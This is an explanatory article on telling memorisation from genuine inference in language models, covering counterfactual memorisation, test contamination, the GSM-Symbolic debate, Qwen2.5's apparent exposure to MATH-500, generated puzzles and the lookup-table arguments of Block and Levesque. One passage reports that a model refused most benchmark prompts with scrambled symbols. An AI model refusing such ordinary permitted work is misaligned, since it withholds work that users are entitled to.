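# Memorisation and genuine inference in language models: telling them apart with large hypothesis spaces and exact answers

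## Why recall and reasoning are hard to tell apart

A language model is a program trained on a very large body of writing to predict how a text continues. When it answers a question correctly, it may have worked the answer out from what the question supplies, or it may have stored the answer, or something close to it, during training. The output alone often does not show which happened. The difference matters when someone uses the model on a question nobody has asked before, where a stored answer is no help.

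A language model can correctly complete "the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin" in two ways. It can infer the answer in two steps, from Dallas to Texas and from Texas to its capital, or it can recall how a similar sentence ended in its training text. The output is the same either way. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, examined the internal workings of Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model from Anthropic, as it completed this sentence. They found a two-step route through an internal representation of Texas and a shortcut operating alongside it. When they suppressed the Texas representation and activated the one for California, the model answered "Sacramento", which is good evidence that the Texas step contributed to the original answer. But this kind of inspection is laborious and partial. It gave the researchers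 satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and it relies on a simplified stand-in for the real model.

One can also try to block the shortcut by filtering the test questions. Yang, Kassner and colleagues (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Perform Latent Multi-Hop Reasoning without Exploiting Shortcuts?*, used two-step questions, such as which country hosted the Summer Olympics in the year Scarlett Johansson was born, and dropped every question whose subject and answer might have appeared together in training. How well this filter works depends on how much one knows about the training text.

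### What a language model does

A model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Scheibner, Smith and Bialek (2025), in *Large language models and the entropy of English*, report that OLMo 2 1B, a small open model, has a vocabulary of 100,278 tokens and that a token covers a little under five characters of ordinary web text on average. Given a sequence of tokens, the model assigns each token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. To generate text, the program running the model picks a token, adds it to the sequence and repeats the calculation.

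The probabilities depend on the model's weights, the adjustable numbers inside it. Training runs through real text, compares the model's probabilities with the token that came next, and shifts the weights to give that token a higher probability. Meta trained Llama 3.2 1B, which has 1.23 billion weights, on up to 9 trillion tokens. The procedure keeps whatever improves the prediction and doesn't favour working an answer out over storing it.

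Most current language models are transformers, which are stacks of two kinds of layer. Attention layers move information between positions in the text, so that the calculation at "is" can draw on "Dallas". Multi-layer perceptron (MLP) layers process each position separately. After the last layer, the model converts the result at the final position into probabilities for the next token.

A trained model can pick up a task from examples in its prompt, ordinarily without any change to its weights. This is called in-context learning. For example, given "chat → cat, chien → dog, cheval →", a capable model continues with "horse". This has the same ambiguity as the Dallas sentence, because the model may have inferred a rule from the examples, or the examples may only have led it to recall French vocabulary already stored in its weights.

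### Memorisation, inference and the ground between

Memorisation means storing particular training items, or answers tied to them, so that performance depends on having seen them. Inference means computing an answer from the evidence given, by a procedure that also works on unseen cases. Inference that takes several steps is usually called reasoning. Lookup means producing an answer by matching the input to a stored entry. A heuristic is a rule that gives right answers on some range of inputs without carrying out the full procedure. For example, naming a state's biggest city as its capital works for Georgia and Massachusetts but fails for Texas.

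These do not sort into two boxes. Even the two-step route to Austin uses two stored facts. Merullo, Vatsavaya and colleagues (2025), in *From Memorization to Reasoning in the Spectrum of Loss Curvature*, give "Paris is the capital of France" as an in-between case, since a model must have stored the fact but can use it in sentences that never occurred in training. They also tried to measure the ground between the extremes. In a 7-billion-weight OLMo model they removed the components of certain weight matrices that, averaged over many texts, had the least effect on the model's predictions. Then they checked how much of its original score the model kept:

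| Kind of task | Share of original score kept |
|---|---|
| Logical reasoning | 95–106% |
| Factual questions with the source text supplied | 93–99% |
| Factual questions from memory | 74–86% |
| Arithmetic-heavy mathematics | 66–74% |
| Reciting memorised passages | 3–16% |

The result for arithmetic is surprising. On one word problem about sheep, the edited model wrote out the same steps as the original but then added 20, 80 and 160 to get 220 instead of 260. Merullo and colleagues leave open whether the model had memorised its sums or whether exact calculation needs machinery that few other tasks use.

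*Reason to Rote* (2025) reports that the components a model uses to memorise wrong answers in its training data overlap heavily with those it uses to compute right ones. The survey *Beyond the Black Box* (2026) describes memories that models assemble from many similar but not identical passages. In *MemoReason* (2026), Tighidet, Mogini and colleagues swapped real names for invented ones and found that familiar material can help a model even when it does not recite a stored answer.

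By contrast, *Generalization or Memorization* (2025) treats recall and reasoning as distinct solutions that a model switches between, rather than points on a continuum. The figures in the table cannot settle this because they are averages over whole tasks. A mixture of two sharply different modes, in proportions that vary from task to task, could produce the same gradual decline.

### A definition by removal

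For a single training item one can make the idea of memorisation exact. Zhang, Ippolito and colleagues (2021), in *Counterfactual Memorization in Neural Language Models*, define the memorisation of an item x as a difference:

mem(x) = (average performance on x of models trained with x) − (average performance on x of models trained without x)

Performance here is the share of tokens in x that the model's top guess gets right. *TRAP* (2026) explains that models trained with x and models trained without it otherwise see the same kind of data, so whatever a model would learn about x from the other documents cancels out, leaving only the effect of x. To estimate the difference in performance, Zhang and colleagues trained 400 models for each dataset, each on a random quarter of the documents. The difference was 0.65 for a press release in capital letters but about 0.04 for template-written notices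 about stock options, since a model can predict one such notice from the others.

A model can also score low on a text it has stored, because the definition measures only dependence on a single training item. If a text has a thousand near-copies in the training data, removing one changes almost nothing, so mem(x) is close to zero even if the model can recite the text word for word.

The removal-based measure also takes far too much computation to apply to a large model. Tiwari, Trachtenberg and Suh (2026), in *A Prior-Aware Metric for Efficiently Distinguishing Memorization from Generalization*, propose a substitute that needs no retraining. A model may give a continuation high probability because it stored that continuation with that opening, or because the continuation is common everywhere, as "John Doe" is in crime reports. To separate these cases, they divide the probability of the continuation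 after its own opening by its average probability after randomly sampled openings. In the largest Llama and OPT models they tested, 55% to 90% of the sequences that earlier methods labelled as memorised failed the new test and may just be common. On 50 examples where retraining was feasible, the new measure had a correlation of 0.71 with the removal-based one, which is respectable for a shortcut but leaves room for many individual errors.

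### Nobody can list what a model has seen

Contamination, the presence of test questions or answers in a model's training data, can turn a test of reasoning into a test of memory. Outsiders usually cannot rule it out, because they cannot search the training data. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 companies on what they disclose. The average was about 40 points out of 100, and training data was among the most opaque topics. No company adequately disclosed how far its training data overlapped with its tests.

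New laws have changed little so far. California and the European Union now require summaries of training data, but Orr (2026), in *What Training Dataset Transparency Mandates Hide*, calls the early disclosures broad and vague. OpenAI's disclosure, for example, lists categories such as publicly available internet sources. Training data is not much better documented for models whose weights anyone can download. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) found that none of sixteen notable open releases came with the full data recipe.

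A few developers publish everything, including the Allen Institute for AI with its OLMo models. *OLMoTrace* (Liu, Blanton and colleagues, 2025) presents a tool that traces these models' output back to their training data, which contains trillions of tokens. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) explains that the tool starts at each word of the output, finds the longest run of text that also occurs in the training data, and then discards any run that lies inside a longer one. Because the tool needs exact matches, it fails when the text is slightly changed. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) reports that renaming the variables in a piece of code breaks the matching runs into short fragments that many documents share, so the true source no longer ranks first.

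Even a complete list of the training data would leave the question open, because "in the training data" has no single workable definition. In *Language Models May Verbatim Complete Text They Were Not Explicitly Trained On*, Liu, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2025) trained models and collected 50-token sequences whose second half the models could complete word for word. They then deleted every exact copy of those sequences from the data and trained new models from scratch. The new models still completed about 40% of the sequences. Some of these had near-duplicates that the deletion missed, and others followed a pattern, such as counting, that a model can continue without having seen the sequence. When partial matches were deleted too, the figure fell to about 1%. Researchers have to choose how much overlap counts. Llama 3's developers looked for shared runs of 8 tokens, while GPT-4's looked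 for shared runs of 50 characters.

### Text comes with no right probabilities

The other obstacle is that nobody can calculate the correct probabilities for natural text, and this would remain true even if every company published its training data. A language model outputs a probability for each possible next word, but a document shows only the word its author wrote, not how likely the alternatives were. If a model gives the next word a probability of 0.3, there is no known correct value to compare it with.

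Large amounts of text do not solve this. The average of −log₂ p, where p is the probability a model gave to the word that actually came next, is an upper bound on the true uncertainty of the text. For ordinary web text, Scheibner and colleagues found that this bound was still falling after about 10,000 characters of context, with no sign of levelling off. It is unknown how far the true uncertainty lies below the bound.

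In *ProbabilityBench*, Dai, Tang and colleagues (2026) simulated peer review, information leaks and company defaults so that they could calculate the true probability of every outcome from the visible facts. Some AI agents reached perfect accuracy on the test cases by looking up the recorded outcomes, but the same predictions scored below the best possible result from the visible facts when judged against the true probabilities. For example, if a company with a 12.3% chance of default does default, an agent that copies "default" from the record is counted as correct. Its answer scores only 0.123 against the true probability, while the best guess from the visible facts, "no default", scores 0.877.

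### A case small enough to calculate

Suppose a hidden rule sends each of the symbols 1, 2 and 3 to one of the same three symbols, with no two going to the same symbol (a symbol may go to itself). There are six such one-to-one maps, and they form the hypothesis space, the set of all rules that could have produced the data. The prior is the probability of each hypothesis before any evidence, here 1/6. Now suppose the evidence is that 1 goes to 2. The posterior is the probability of each hypothesis given this evidence. Bayes' rule calculates it by multiplying each prior by the probability of the evidence under that hypothesis, then rescaling the results so that they add up to 1.

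| 1 goes to | 2 goes to | 3 goes to | Prior | Posterior after 1→2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 3 | 1/6 | 0 |
| 1 | 3 | 2 | 1/6 | 0 |
| 2 | 1 | 3 | 1/6 | 1/2 |
| 2 | 3 | 1 | 1/6 | 1/2 |
| 3 | 1 | 2 | 1/6 | 0 |
| 3 | 2 | 1 | 1/6 | 0 |

One surviving map sends 2 to 1 and the other sends it to 3, so the right prediction gives each answer a probability of 1/2. This prediction is called the posterior predictive. It averages the hypotheses' probabilities for the next observation, using the posterior as weights. Entropy, −Σ p log₂ p, measures how uncertain a prediction is, in bits. An even split between two answers has an entropy of 1 bit. Before any evidence, the prediction for 1 was split evenly between three answers, which is 1.58 bits. Once a second pair is known, the entropy is zero. The prediction also depends on the prior. If the first surviving map had a prior probability twice that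 of the second, the prediction would be 2/3 against 1/3 and the entropy would be 0.92 bits.

The posterior predictive is also what a language model's training rewards. The training penalty, cross-entropy, is the average of −log₂ q(y | x, c), where q is the probability that the model gives to the true answer y for a query x after a context c. Agarwal, Dalal and Misra (2025), in *The Bayesian Geometry of Transformer Attention*, state the result for tasks that depend on a hidden hypothesis θ: the predictor with the lowest expected cross-entropy is

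p(y | x, c) = Σ p(y | x, θ) p(θ | c), summed over all θ.

The proof takes a few lines. Fix x and c, and write p(y) for the true probability of y given both. The expected penalty splits into two parts:

−Σ p(y) log₂ q(y) = −Σ p(y) log₂ p(y) + Σ p(y) log₂ (p(y)/q(y))

The first part is the entropy of p, which does not depend on q. The second is the Kullback–Leibler divergence of q from p. Because the logarithm is concave, this part is never negative, and it is zero only if q equals p. So the best predictor equals p for every query and context. Averaging over the hypotheses then gives the formula above, provided that the context adds no information about y once θ and x are known, and that the choice of query gives no information about θ. In the three-symbol case, a predictor that answers 1 with probability 0.9 and 3 with probability 0.1 has an average loss of 1.74 bits, compared with 1 bit for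 the even split.

This proof doesn't refer to a network, so the result holds for transformers and every other architecture, but it doesn't show what a trained network does. A real network may be too small to represent the best predictor, or its training may stop at a different predictor. A perfect score also doesn't show how the network got it. A table of 57 entries covers every possible question about three symbols, counting different orders of the pairs separately, and a model that had stored the table would match the posterior predictive exactly.

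Agarwal and colleagues therefore combine two controls in tasks they call Bayesian wind tunnels. The first is a hypothesis space too large to store, which is meant to rule out a table of past cases as the source of the model's answers. The second is an exact answer, calculated from the known process that generated the data, which is meant to show how far each of the model's probabilities is from the right one.

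## Mathematics problems: reworded, generated and unsolved

Exact answers are easy to get in mathematics, because a short program can calculate the answer to a sum. A large hypothesis space is harder to get. A model trained on the web has probably seen many standard test questions with their solutions, and there are few enough well-known school problems for a model to store them. Researchers have responded by rewording old problems, generating new ones and, most recently, testing models on problems that nobody had solved.

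### Turning school problems into templates

GSM8K is a public collection of about 8,800 school word problems that need only the four basic arithmetic operations. In one problem, there are 31 building blocks, 8 stuffed animals and 9 stacking rings, and a new tube of bouncy balls brings the total to 62 toys. The task is to find how many balls were in the tube, and the answer is 14.

In *GSM-Symbolic*, Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues (2024) turned 100 such questions into templates by replacing the names and numbers with blanks. Each blank has a range of permitted values, and further conditions keep the answer a whole number. They filled each template 50 times to make 50 tests of 100 questions. They checked ten versions of each template by hand and re-examined any question that fewer than two models answered correctly. They tested 25 models, giving each one eight worked examples and having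 it write out its steps before answering.

A model that had stored the original answers should do worse on the new versions, and most models did. The table gives the percentage of correct answers for six of them.

| Model | Original 100 questions | New names and numbers | Two clauses added | One irrelevant clause added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B Instruct v0.1 | 42 | 30.5 | 4.0 | 10.1 |
| Llama 3 8B Instruct | 74 | 74.6 | 28.3 | 18.6 |
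| Gemma 2 9B Instruct | 87 | 79.1 | 41.8 | 22.3 |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 88 | 82.1 | 44.8 | 22.4 |
| GPT-4o | 95 | 94.9 | 88.0 | 63.1 |
| o1-preview | 96 | 92.7 | 94.0 | 77.4 |

When Mirzadeh and colleagues changed only the names in the problems, scores stayed close to those on the originals. Scores fell more when they changed the numbers. Models that recalled stored answers would show this pattern, because the old answer is still correct after a name change, but so would models that were weak at arithmetic. Mirzadeh and colleagues favoured a version of the first explanation, suggesting that the models were copying solution steps from their training data rather than reasoning logically.

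### Objections to the drops

The original score comes from only 100 questions. A model with an 85% chance of getting each one right will score 85 on average, with a standard deviation of √(100 × 0.85 × 0.15), or about 3.6, so a score of 80 or 90 would be unremarkable. Ivanova, Ilievski and Konstantinov (2025), in *Towards more rigorous evaluations of language models*, allowed for this variation and found no significant difference for 21 of the 25 models. Three did significantly worse on the new versions of the questions and one, Llama 3 8B, did better. Two of these four results look doubtful because of what appears to be a copying error. The published table gives Gemma 7B and Llama 3 8B exactly the same scores on the new versions as their instruction-tuned counterparts, although the scores on the original questions differ by 17 and 13 points.

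Mirzadeh and colleagues treat the original score as a fixed number and test whether the 50 new scores differ from it. By that test, nearly all the drops they examined are significant, though they accept that the drops are not significant under their critics' assumptions. A better comparison treats the original questions as one more draw from the templates. If the original names and numbers are typical, a model's original score should fall within the spread of its 50 new ones. Gemma 2 9B's original score is 2.6 standard deviations above the average of its new scores, which is hard to attribute to chance. The gap is 1.7 standard deviations for Phi-3.5-mini and practically zero for GPT-4o.

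Apart from any effect of chance, the new questions are harder. In the template for the toy problem, the total ranges from 100 to 500 and the number of balls from 85 to 200, so the template cannot generate the original problem. Ivanova and colleagues measured how often two of the models make mistakes when adding numbers of different lengths. They estimated that the larger numbers alone would lower Phi-3.5-mini's score on this template by 4.5 points. Its score across all the templates fell by 5.9 points.

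Mirzadeh and colleagues had looked into arithmetic and thought it unimportant. Of the equations Gemma 2 9B wrote, 98.9% were correct on the original questions and 98.3% on the new ones. But at those rates, the chance of getting every equation right in a four-equation solution falls from 95.7% to 93.4%, which would account for about 2 of the 8 points that Gemma lost.

Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez (2026), in *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest*, re-ran 20 of the open models. Their analysis gave each template its own level of difficulty, because 50 versions of one question are not independent of each other. Eight models' performance still changed significantly, but for four of them the change was no longer significant once the analysis accounted for the size of the numbers in the questions.

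Długosz and colleagues then varied the layout of the worked examples to see what made the drop disappear. Phi-2's drop disappeared when the model wrote a program and a computer did the calculations, which points to weak arithmetic. Gemma 2B's disappeared when the examples began by listing the given quantities, so that model may have had trouble keeping track of what each number referred to. Gemma 2 9B and Mathstral 7B were the only models for which they found no better explanation than patterns learnt in training. All the models they tested were small, with under 30 billion weights, and dated from 2024 or earlier.

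### Irrelevant clauses and newer models

The drop in the last column of the table is much too large to be due to chance. Ivanova and colleagues found that every model did significantly worse when the question contained an irrelevant clause. In one such question, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, "but five of them were a bit smaller than average". The correct total is 190, but OpenAI's o1-mini and Llama 3 8B both subtracted the five small kiwis and answered 185.

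*Revisiting GSM-Symbolic* (2026) offers a more charitable reading, that a solver may reasonably assume any detail in a question matters. Mirzadeh and colleagues did not release their questions with distracting clauses, so the re-test used 945 new ones, with clauses written by Claude Opus 4.6. On the full set, GPT-4o and two Claude models showed drops close to the original ones. GPT-5.5 then classified 117 of the clauses as truly irrelevant, such as a bulk discount that did not apply to the quantity in the question. On the questions with those clauses, the drop was between 0 and 2 points, which is indistinguishable from zero.

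The filter is a weak point because if one strong model discards the clauses it marks as confusing, other strong models will naturally do well on the rest. Claude Opus kept 36% of the clauses instead of 12%, so the two judges often disagreed. But the drop also disappeared on the clauses Opus kept, so this result does not depend on one judge's choices.

Other tests of newer models also show that rewording matters less than it did. Golsefid (2026), in *Measuring Stability and Failure Behavior in Language Models Under Structured Perturbations*, altered the same 100 school problems in graded steps. The stronger of the four models tested coped well with paraphrase, typing errors and odd formatting. All four did badly when the prompt contained conflicting instructions or the problem rested on an impossible premise. In the second case, they tended to calculate an answer instead of pointing out the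 impossibility.

*Robust Reasoning Benchmark* (2026) uses harder problems, from the AIME, an American competition for school students, and changes the form of the text in 13 ways. GPT-5.4 lost 3% on average and Gemini 3.1 Pro lost 8%, while the open model Qwen3-30B lost 47%. Claude Opus 4.6 lost 52%, largely because it refused most prompts in which the symbols had been scrambled. Refusals lower the score as much as wrong answers do, but they don't show whether the model had memorised the problems.

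### Real articles with invented facts

In September 2026 Tighidet and colleagues applied the template idea to reading. Their test, MemoReason, uses the opening sections of 100 Wikipedia articles on famous subjects, such as the Apollo programme, with 12 questions on each. They made ten fictional versions of each article by replacing its people, places, dates and quantities. Rules keep each version coherent. For example, figures must still add up to their stated total, and events must stay in order. Some questions only require finding a fact, while others require a calculation, a comparison of dates or some other inference.

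All nine models did worse on the invented articles when the correct answer changed with the facts. On the questions that required reasoning, scores fell by 6.5 to 8.1 points, with a drop of 7.8 for the strongest model, Claude Sonnet 4.6.

The design allows a direct check for recall, because a model that ignores the invented article and answers from memory should give the real-world fact as its wrong answer. Tighidet and colleagues found that only 1.0% to 3.2% of the wrong answers to reasoning questions were the real-world fact. They conclude that direct recall of facts is not the dominant bias in recent models, although familiar material clearly helps these models.

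This rules out one kind of recall but not another. An invented name may give the model nothing to look up, but on the real article the same model could still rely on a stored fact. That fact would be correct there, so no error would reveal the recall. In a further experiment, Tighidet and colleagues replaced more and more of the names and numbers. Accuracy fell until about half were invented, then partly recovered. Models did worst on articles that mixed familiar names with false facts, as one would expect if stored facts interfere with what the article states. Longer written reasoning did not remove the gap between real and invented articles. For the open model GPT-OSS 20B, the gap was 3.1 points at low effort and 4.4 at high effort, too small a change to count as an increase.

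### Why a steady score is not proof of reasoning

A fall in score does not establish recall, because larger numbers, an unfamiliar layout, an ambiguous clause or a refusal can also cause it. Concluding that a model reasons because its score holds steady is just as risky, since the model may have stored the outline of a solution instead of the answer. For the toy problem, the outline is "subtract the three known quantities from the total", and a model that has stored it can score perfectly on every version of the template. The outline is a heuristic in the sense used here, because it fails on a question that looks the same but needs a different calculation.

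Adding clauses is a better test of this than changing numbers, because the memorised outline no longer fits the question. With two clauses added, Gemma 2 9B's score fell from 79.1 to 41.8, whereas o1-preview's stayed at 94.0. The test works only if the model has not seen the altered questions. Mirzadeh and colleagues published their templates and the questions made from them, so later models may have trained on both.

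### Qwen2.5 and MATH-500

Generating fresh problems avoids the argument about how much rewording is enough. A case from 2025 shows how much difference it can make.

Qwen2.5-Math-7B is a mathematics model from Alibaba's open Qwen2.5 family. Several groups had trained it further by reinforcement learning. The model writes several solutions to a problem, a program gives each a reward of 1 if the final answer is right and 0 if it is wrong, and training makes the rewarded solutions more likely. This raised the model's score on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition-style problems. The score rose even when the program gave rewards at random or rewarded a particular wrong answer. Such rewards did little for Llama 3.1 8B, a model of similar size from Meta.

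Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning or Memorization?*, considered two explanations. Qwen might be so capable in mathematics that almost any training brings out its ability, or it might have seen the test. To check for contamination, they gave each model the beginning of a question to continue. Given "For how many positive integers n > 1 is", Qwen2.5-7B, the general-purpose model of the same size, continued with "2²⁴ a perfect nth power?", exactly as in the test, and gave the correct answer, 7. Llama continued with a different question. The table shows how often the mathematics model and Llama, given the first 60% of a question, reproduced the rest exactly.

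| Test | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 54.6% | 3.8% |
| AMC (American school competition) | 42.2% | 0% |
| AIME 2024 | 20.0% | 0% |
| AIME 2025 | 0% | 0% |
| LiveMathBench, May 2025 version | 0% | 0% |

The last two tests appeared after Qwen2.5 did. This pattern is hard to explain except by exposure to the older questions. Qwen2.5-Math-7B also gave the right final answer to 53.6% of the truncated MATH-500 questions. That is weaker evidence than it seems, because the model may have completed the question from memory and then worked out the answer.

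Next, Wu and colleagues wrote a program that generates arithmetic expressions of any length from whole numbers up to 100 and their fractions, squares and cubes. One expression with five steps was

45² − (94/6) / ((76/4)/(19/5) − 35³) + 81²

which comes to about 8586.0004. Six whole numbers from 0 to 100 joined by any of the four operations already allow about 10¹⁵ expressions, so a model is very unlikely to have met a given one. The answers often have many decimals and an exact match is rare, so they replaced the all-or-nothing reward with a graded one. For a model's answer a and the true answer b it is

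r = 1 − 0.5 × min(|a − b|, 1) − 0.5 × min(|a − b| / |b|, 1)

with a tiny constant added to |b| to avoid division by zero. An exact answer earns 1 and a wildly wrong one earns 0.

The effect disappeared on this set. With correct rewards, Qwen2.5-Math-7B improved steadily and overtook the best of 16 attempts by the model before this training. Random rewards and rewards for wrong answers made training unstable and brought no reliable gain. Inverting the reward, so that worse answers earned more, made performance collapse.

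Wu and colleagues also explain how random rewards could help a model that has stored the answers. The training method limits how far the probability of a token can move, in their example 20% either way. When the rewards are random, these limits on average push a probability back down if it rises above the upper limit and back up if it falls below the lower one. For a token with a probability of 0.85, the upper limit is 1.02, which no probability can reach, so only the upward push remains. For a token at 0.5, the limits are 0.4 and 0.6, and the probability mostly stays between them, where there is no push. Random rewards therefore strengthen tokens that were already very likely, and on a memorised test these include the right answers.

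Part of the gain on MATH-500 also came from the format of the questions. The testers had wrapped each one in a chat format that the untrained model had never learnt, which lowered its starting score. Without the wrapper it did much better from the start, so much of what looked like learning was the model getting used to the format.

There is very strong evidence that Qwen2.5 had seen MATH-500, but slightly weaker evidence that this explains the effect of random rewards, because the generated sums are a different kind of problem from those in MATH-500, as well as being newer. Random rewards might strengthen some general habit that helps with competition problems but not with long calculations. A cleaner test would train the model with random rewards and then test it on competition problems newer than the model.

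The contamination also complicates other findings about these models. In *Large Reasoning Models Are (Not Yet) Multilingual Latent Reasoners*, Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) cut off the written reasoning of three models built on Qwen2.5 and asked for an answer. In English and other widely used languages, the largest model solved about a fifth of a set of GSM8K problems before writing any steps, but it rarely did this with AIME problems. The researchers attribute the early answers mainly to calculation inside the network, with some memorisation. Because models in this family can recite other public tests, it is hard to tell whether a correct answer without written steps was calculated or memorised.

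### Knights and knaves

Researchers can also use generated problems to create contamination on purpose and measure its effects. Xie, Huang and colleagues (2024) did this in *On Memorization of Large Language Models in Logical Reasoning*, using puzzles about an island where knights always tell the truth and knaves always lie. The solver has to work out who is which. Suppose Ann says "Bob is a knave" and Bob says "Ann and I are of different kinds". If Ann were a knight, Bob would be a knave telling the truth, which is impossible. So Ann is a knave and her remark is false, which makes Bob a knight, and his remark is true.

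A program generated such puzzles for groups of different sizes and made sure that each had exactly one solution. It could also alter a puzzle slightly, changing either the logic or only the wording, such as the names or the order of the statements. For example, if Ann says "Bob is a knight" instead, the logic changes and both of them are knaves. A model that had memorised the first puzzle would probably still give the old answer.

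Xie and colleagues trained models on a known set of puzzles, then tested them on altered versions of the same puzzles and on entirely new ones. They define a memorisation score as

A × (1 − C)

where A is the share of the puzzles that the model solves and C is the share of those solved puzzles that it still solves after a small alteration. Suppose a model solves 95 of 100 puzzles and 38 of the 95 when altered. Then A is 0.95, C is 0.4 and the score is 0.57. Multiplying by A keeps a model that solves almost nothing from counting as a heavy memoriser.

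Training raised this score on the training puzzles. It also raised accuracy on new puzzles, even when the models saw answers without worked steps, and practice on puzzles of one size helped with other sizes. Memorisation and reasoning can grow together because both reduce the training penalty. A procedure that solves most of the puzzles reduces it, and storing the answers to the rest reduces it further.

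The score measures more than memory, because a model with an unreliable procedure will also solve some puzzles and fail on their altered versions, even if it has never seen either. Comparing the score on training puzzles with the score on new ones isolates memory.

### Problems that nobody had solved

A generated puzzle is new, but its type is familiar. The answer to an open research problem did not exist when the model was trained, unless someone had published a solution that nobody noticed. Two of the most famous open problems in mathematics were solved in autumn 2026. In September OpenAI released a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of fluid flow. On 20 November Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found while working with Claude. The hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859, concerns how the prime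 numbers are distributed.

Alpöge published the proof in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step of an argument. Williams (2026) reports in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* that the proof runs to 17 million lines and that independent mathematicians confirmed it the next day with several different checking programs. The checker accepts or rejects each step regardless of how persuasive it sounds, so it provides exact ground truth, which ordinary writing never does. Yates (2026) points out in *AI may have helped solve the most famous problem in maths* that people must still make sure that the theorem stated in Lean is the intended one. The Lean Focused Research Organization and the Mathlib Initiative, which support Lean and its library of mathematics, endorsed the proof of the classical conjecture the day after the announcement.

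Only the proof is evidence against recall, because most mathematicians already believed the hypothesis and a model could have learned the answer "true" from textbooks. It is also unclear how much of the reasoning was Claude's. According to MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026), Alpöge directed the search, starting with an easier version of the problem and then moving to a setting where two ideas could be combined. Claude's main contribution was reportedly an important idea near the end of the proof. A single success also doesn't establish a success rate, which would require knowing how many other open problems the same model had tried and failed to solve.

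A new answer can still come from an old method, as recent records for elliptic curves show. An elliptic curve is the set of solutions to an equation such as y² = x³ + ax + b, and its rank is, roughly, the number of independent solutions in whole numbers and fractions. In November 2026, Quanta Magazine reported in *Race to find high-ranking curves shows AI's current limits* that AI-assisted searches had raised the record rank from at least 29 to at least 32 since August. No model can have recalled the new curves, because nobody had found them before, but the searches used a technique that the mathematician Noam Elkies pioneered in 2006.

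Using a stored method on a new case is still inference as defined here, just as a pupil who applies long division is still dividing. The rank records are therefore good evidence against recall of answers, but they are no evidence that a model can invent a method. It is harder to tell whether the proof of the Riemann hypothesis contains new ideas, because it came without a paper to explain it and nobody can easily read its 17 million lines of code to find them.

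## The lookup table that cannot exist

The sums that Wu and colleagues generated were a good test for Qwen2.5 because there were too many to have appeared in its training data. A count of this kind can also show that a model has not stored its answers, if we know roughly how much a model can store. This argument is older than language models and comes from a philosophical debate about whether a machine could hold a conversation by looking up every reply.

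### A conversation from a list

In 1950 Alan Turing proposed judging a machine by whether a person exchanging typed messages with it could tell it from a human. The philosopher Ned Block, in *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), objected to this test by describing an imaginary machine that would pass an hour-long version of it. Its programmers list every exchange of sentences that two people could type in an hour and keep those in which one side's replies are always sensible. When the judge types a sentence, the machine finds the stored conversations that begin with it, picks one at random and types its second sentence. After the judge replies, the machine finds the conversations that begin with those three sentences and types the fourth sentence of one of them.

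This machine would reply sensibly whatever the judge typed, but Block says it has "the intelligence of a toaster", because all the cleverness in its replies comes from its programmers. He compares it to a man who plays two chess grandmasters at once by copying each one's moves against the other, so that his brilliant games are no evidence of his own brilliance. Block concludes that whether behaviour is intelligent depends on the processing that produces it, a view he calls psychologism. *Behaviorism and psychologism*, a reply to Block, argues that the machine's linguistic behaviour is what matters, not its inner process.

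Block knew the list would be impossibly long. He assumed 10¹⁵ meaningful sentences of twenty words and 100 sentences in an hour, which makes 10¹⁵⁰⁰ strings. He thought the number didn't matter, because he was arguing against a definition of "intelligent" as "able to reply sensibly". One conceivable counterexample refutes that definition, even if nobody could build the machine.

That is a fair answer about definitions, but someone testing a real machine wants to know how it produced its answers, and can rule out a table that cannot exist.

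### The Summation Room

The computer scientist Hector Levesque made this point in *Is it Enough to Get the Behaviour Right?* (2009) using addition, where the size of the table is easy to calculate. He was arguing against John Searle's Chinese Room, a 1980 thought experiment in which a man who knows no Chinese follows a book of instructions to produce replies that Chinese speakers find natural. Searle held that the man could memorise the whole book and still understand no Chinese, but Levesque replied that this depends on the book.

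In Levesque's Summation Room, a person who cannot add is given a list of twenty ten-digit numbers and must return their total. The person has a book, Book A, with ten billion chapters, each with ten billion sections, each with ten billion subsections, and so on to a depth of twenty. The person turns to the chapter given by the first number, then to the section given by the second, and so on, finding the total after the twentieth. Levesque considers it uncontroversial that this person is not adding, and would not be adding even after memorising the book.

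But Book A needs an entry for every possible list, which makes (10¹⁰)²⁰ = 10²⁰⁰ entries. Levesque puts the number of atoms in the universe at about 10¹⁰⁰, so each atom would have to hold 10¹⁰⁰ entries. The usual estimate for the observable universe is much lower, around 10⁸⁰, which strengthens his argument because each atom would then have to hold 10¹²⁰ entries. A partial book with 10²⁰ entries, about the most that Levesque thought anyone could store in 2009, would cover a randomly chosen list with a probability of only 10⁻¹⁸⁰.

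Book B is the size of a pamphlet. It has a 10×10 table with the sum of any two digits, and four procedures that build on one another:

1. Look up the sum of two digits in the table.
2. Add a digit to a three-digit number by looking up one place at a time and carrying.
3. Add up a column of twenty digits by adding each digit in turn to a running total, which starts at whatever the previous column carried over.
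4. Go through the ten columns from right to left. Write down the last digit of each column's total and carry the rest, and for the leftmost column write down the whole total.

Suppose all twenty numbers are 7,777,777,777. The right-hand column adds up to 140, so the person writes 0 and carries 14. The next column comes to 154, so the person writes 4 and carries 15. Every column after that comes to 155, and the answer is 155,555,555,540. The calculation takes 600 lookups in a table of 100 entries.

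Levesque says this person really is adding, even if they have never heard of addition, because the procedure is much like the one children learn at school. He then asks whether the table's small size matters. Book C comes with a device that stores the sum of every pair of ten-digit numbers, 10²⁰ sums in all. The person uses it to add each number on the list to a running total and keeps track of the carries. Levesque counts this as adding too, because the method treats each ten-digit number as a single digit in base 10¹⁰, just as one could add in base 100 with a 100×100 table or in binary with a 2×2 table.

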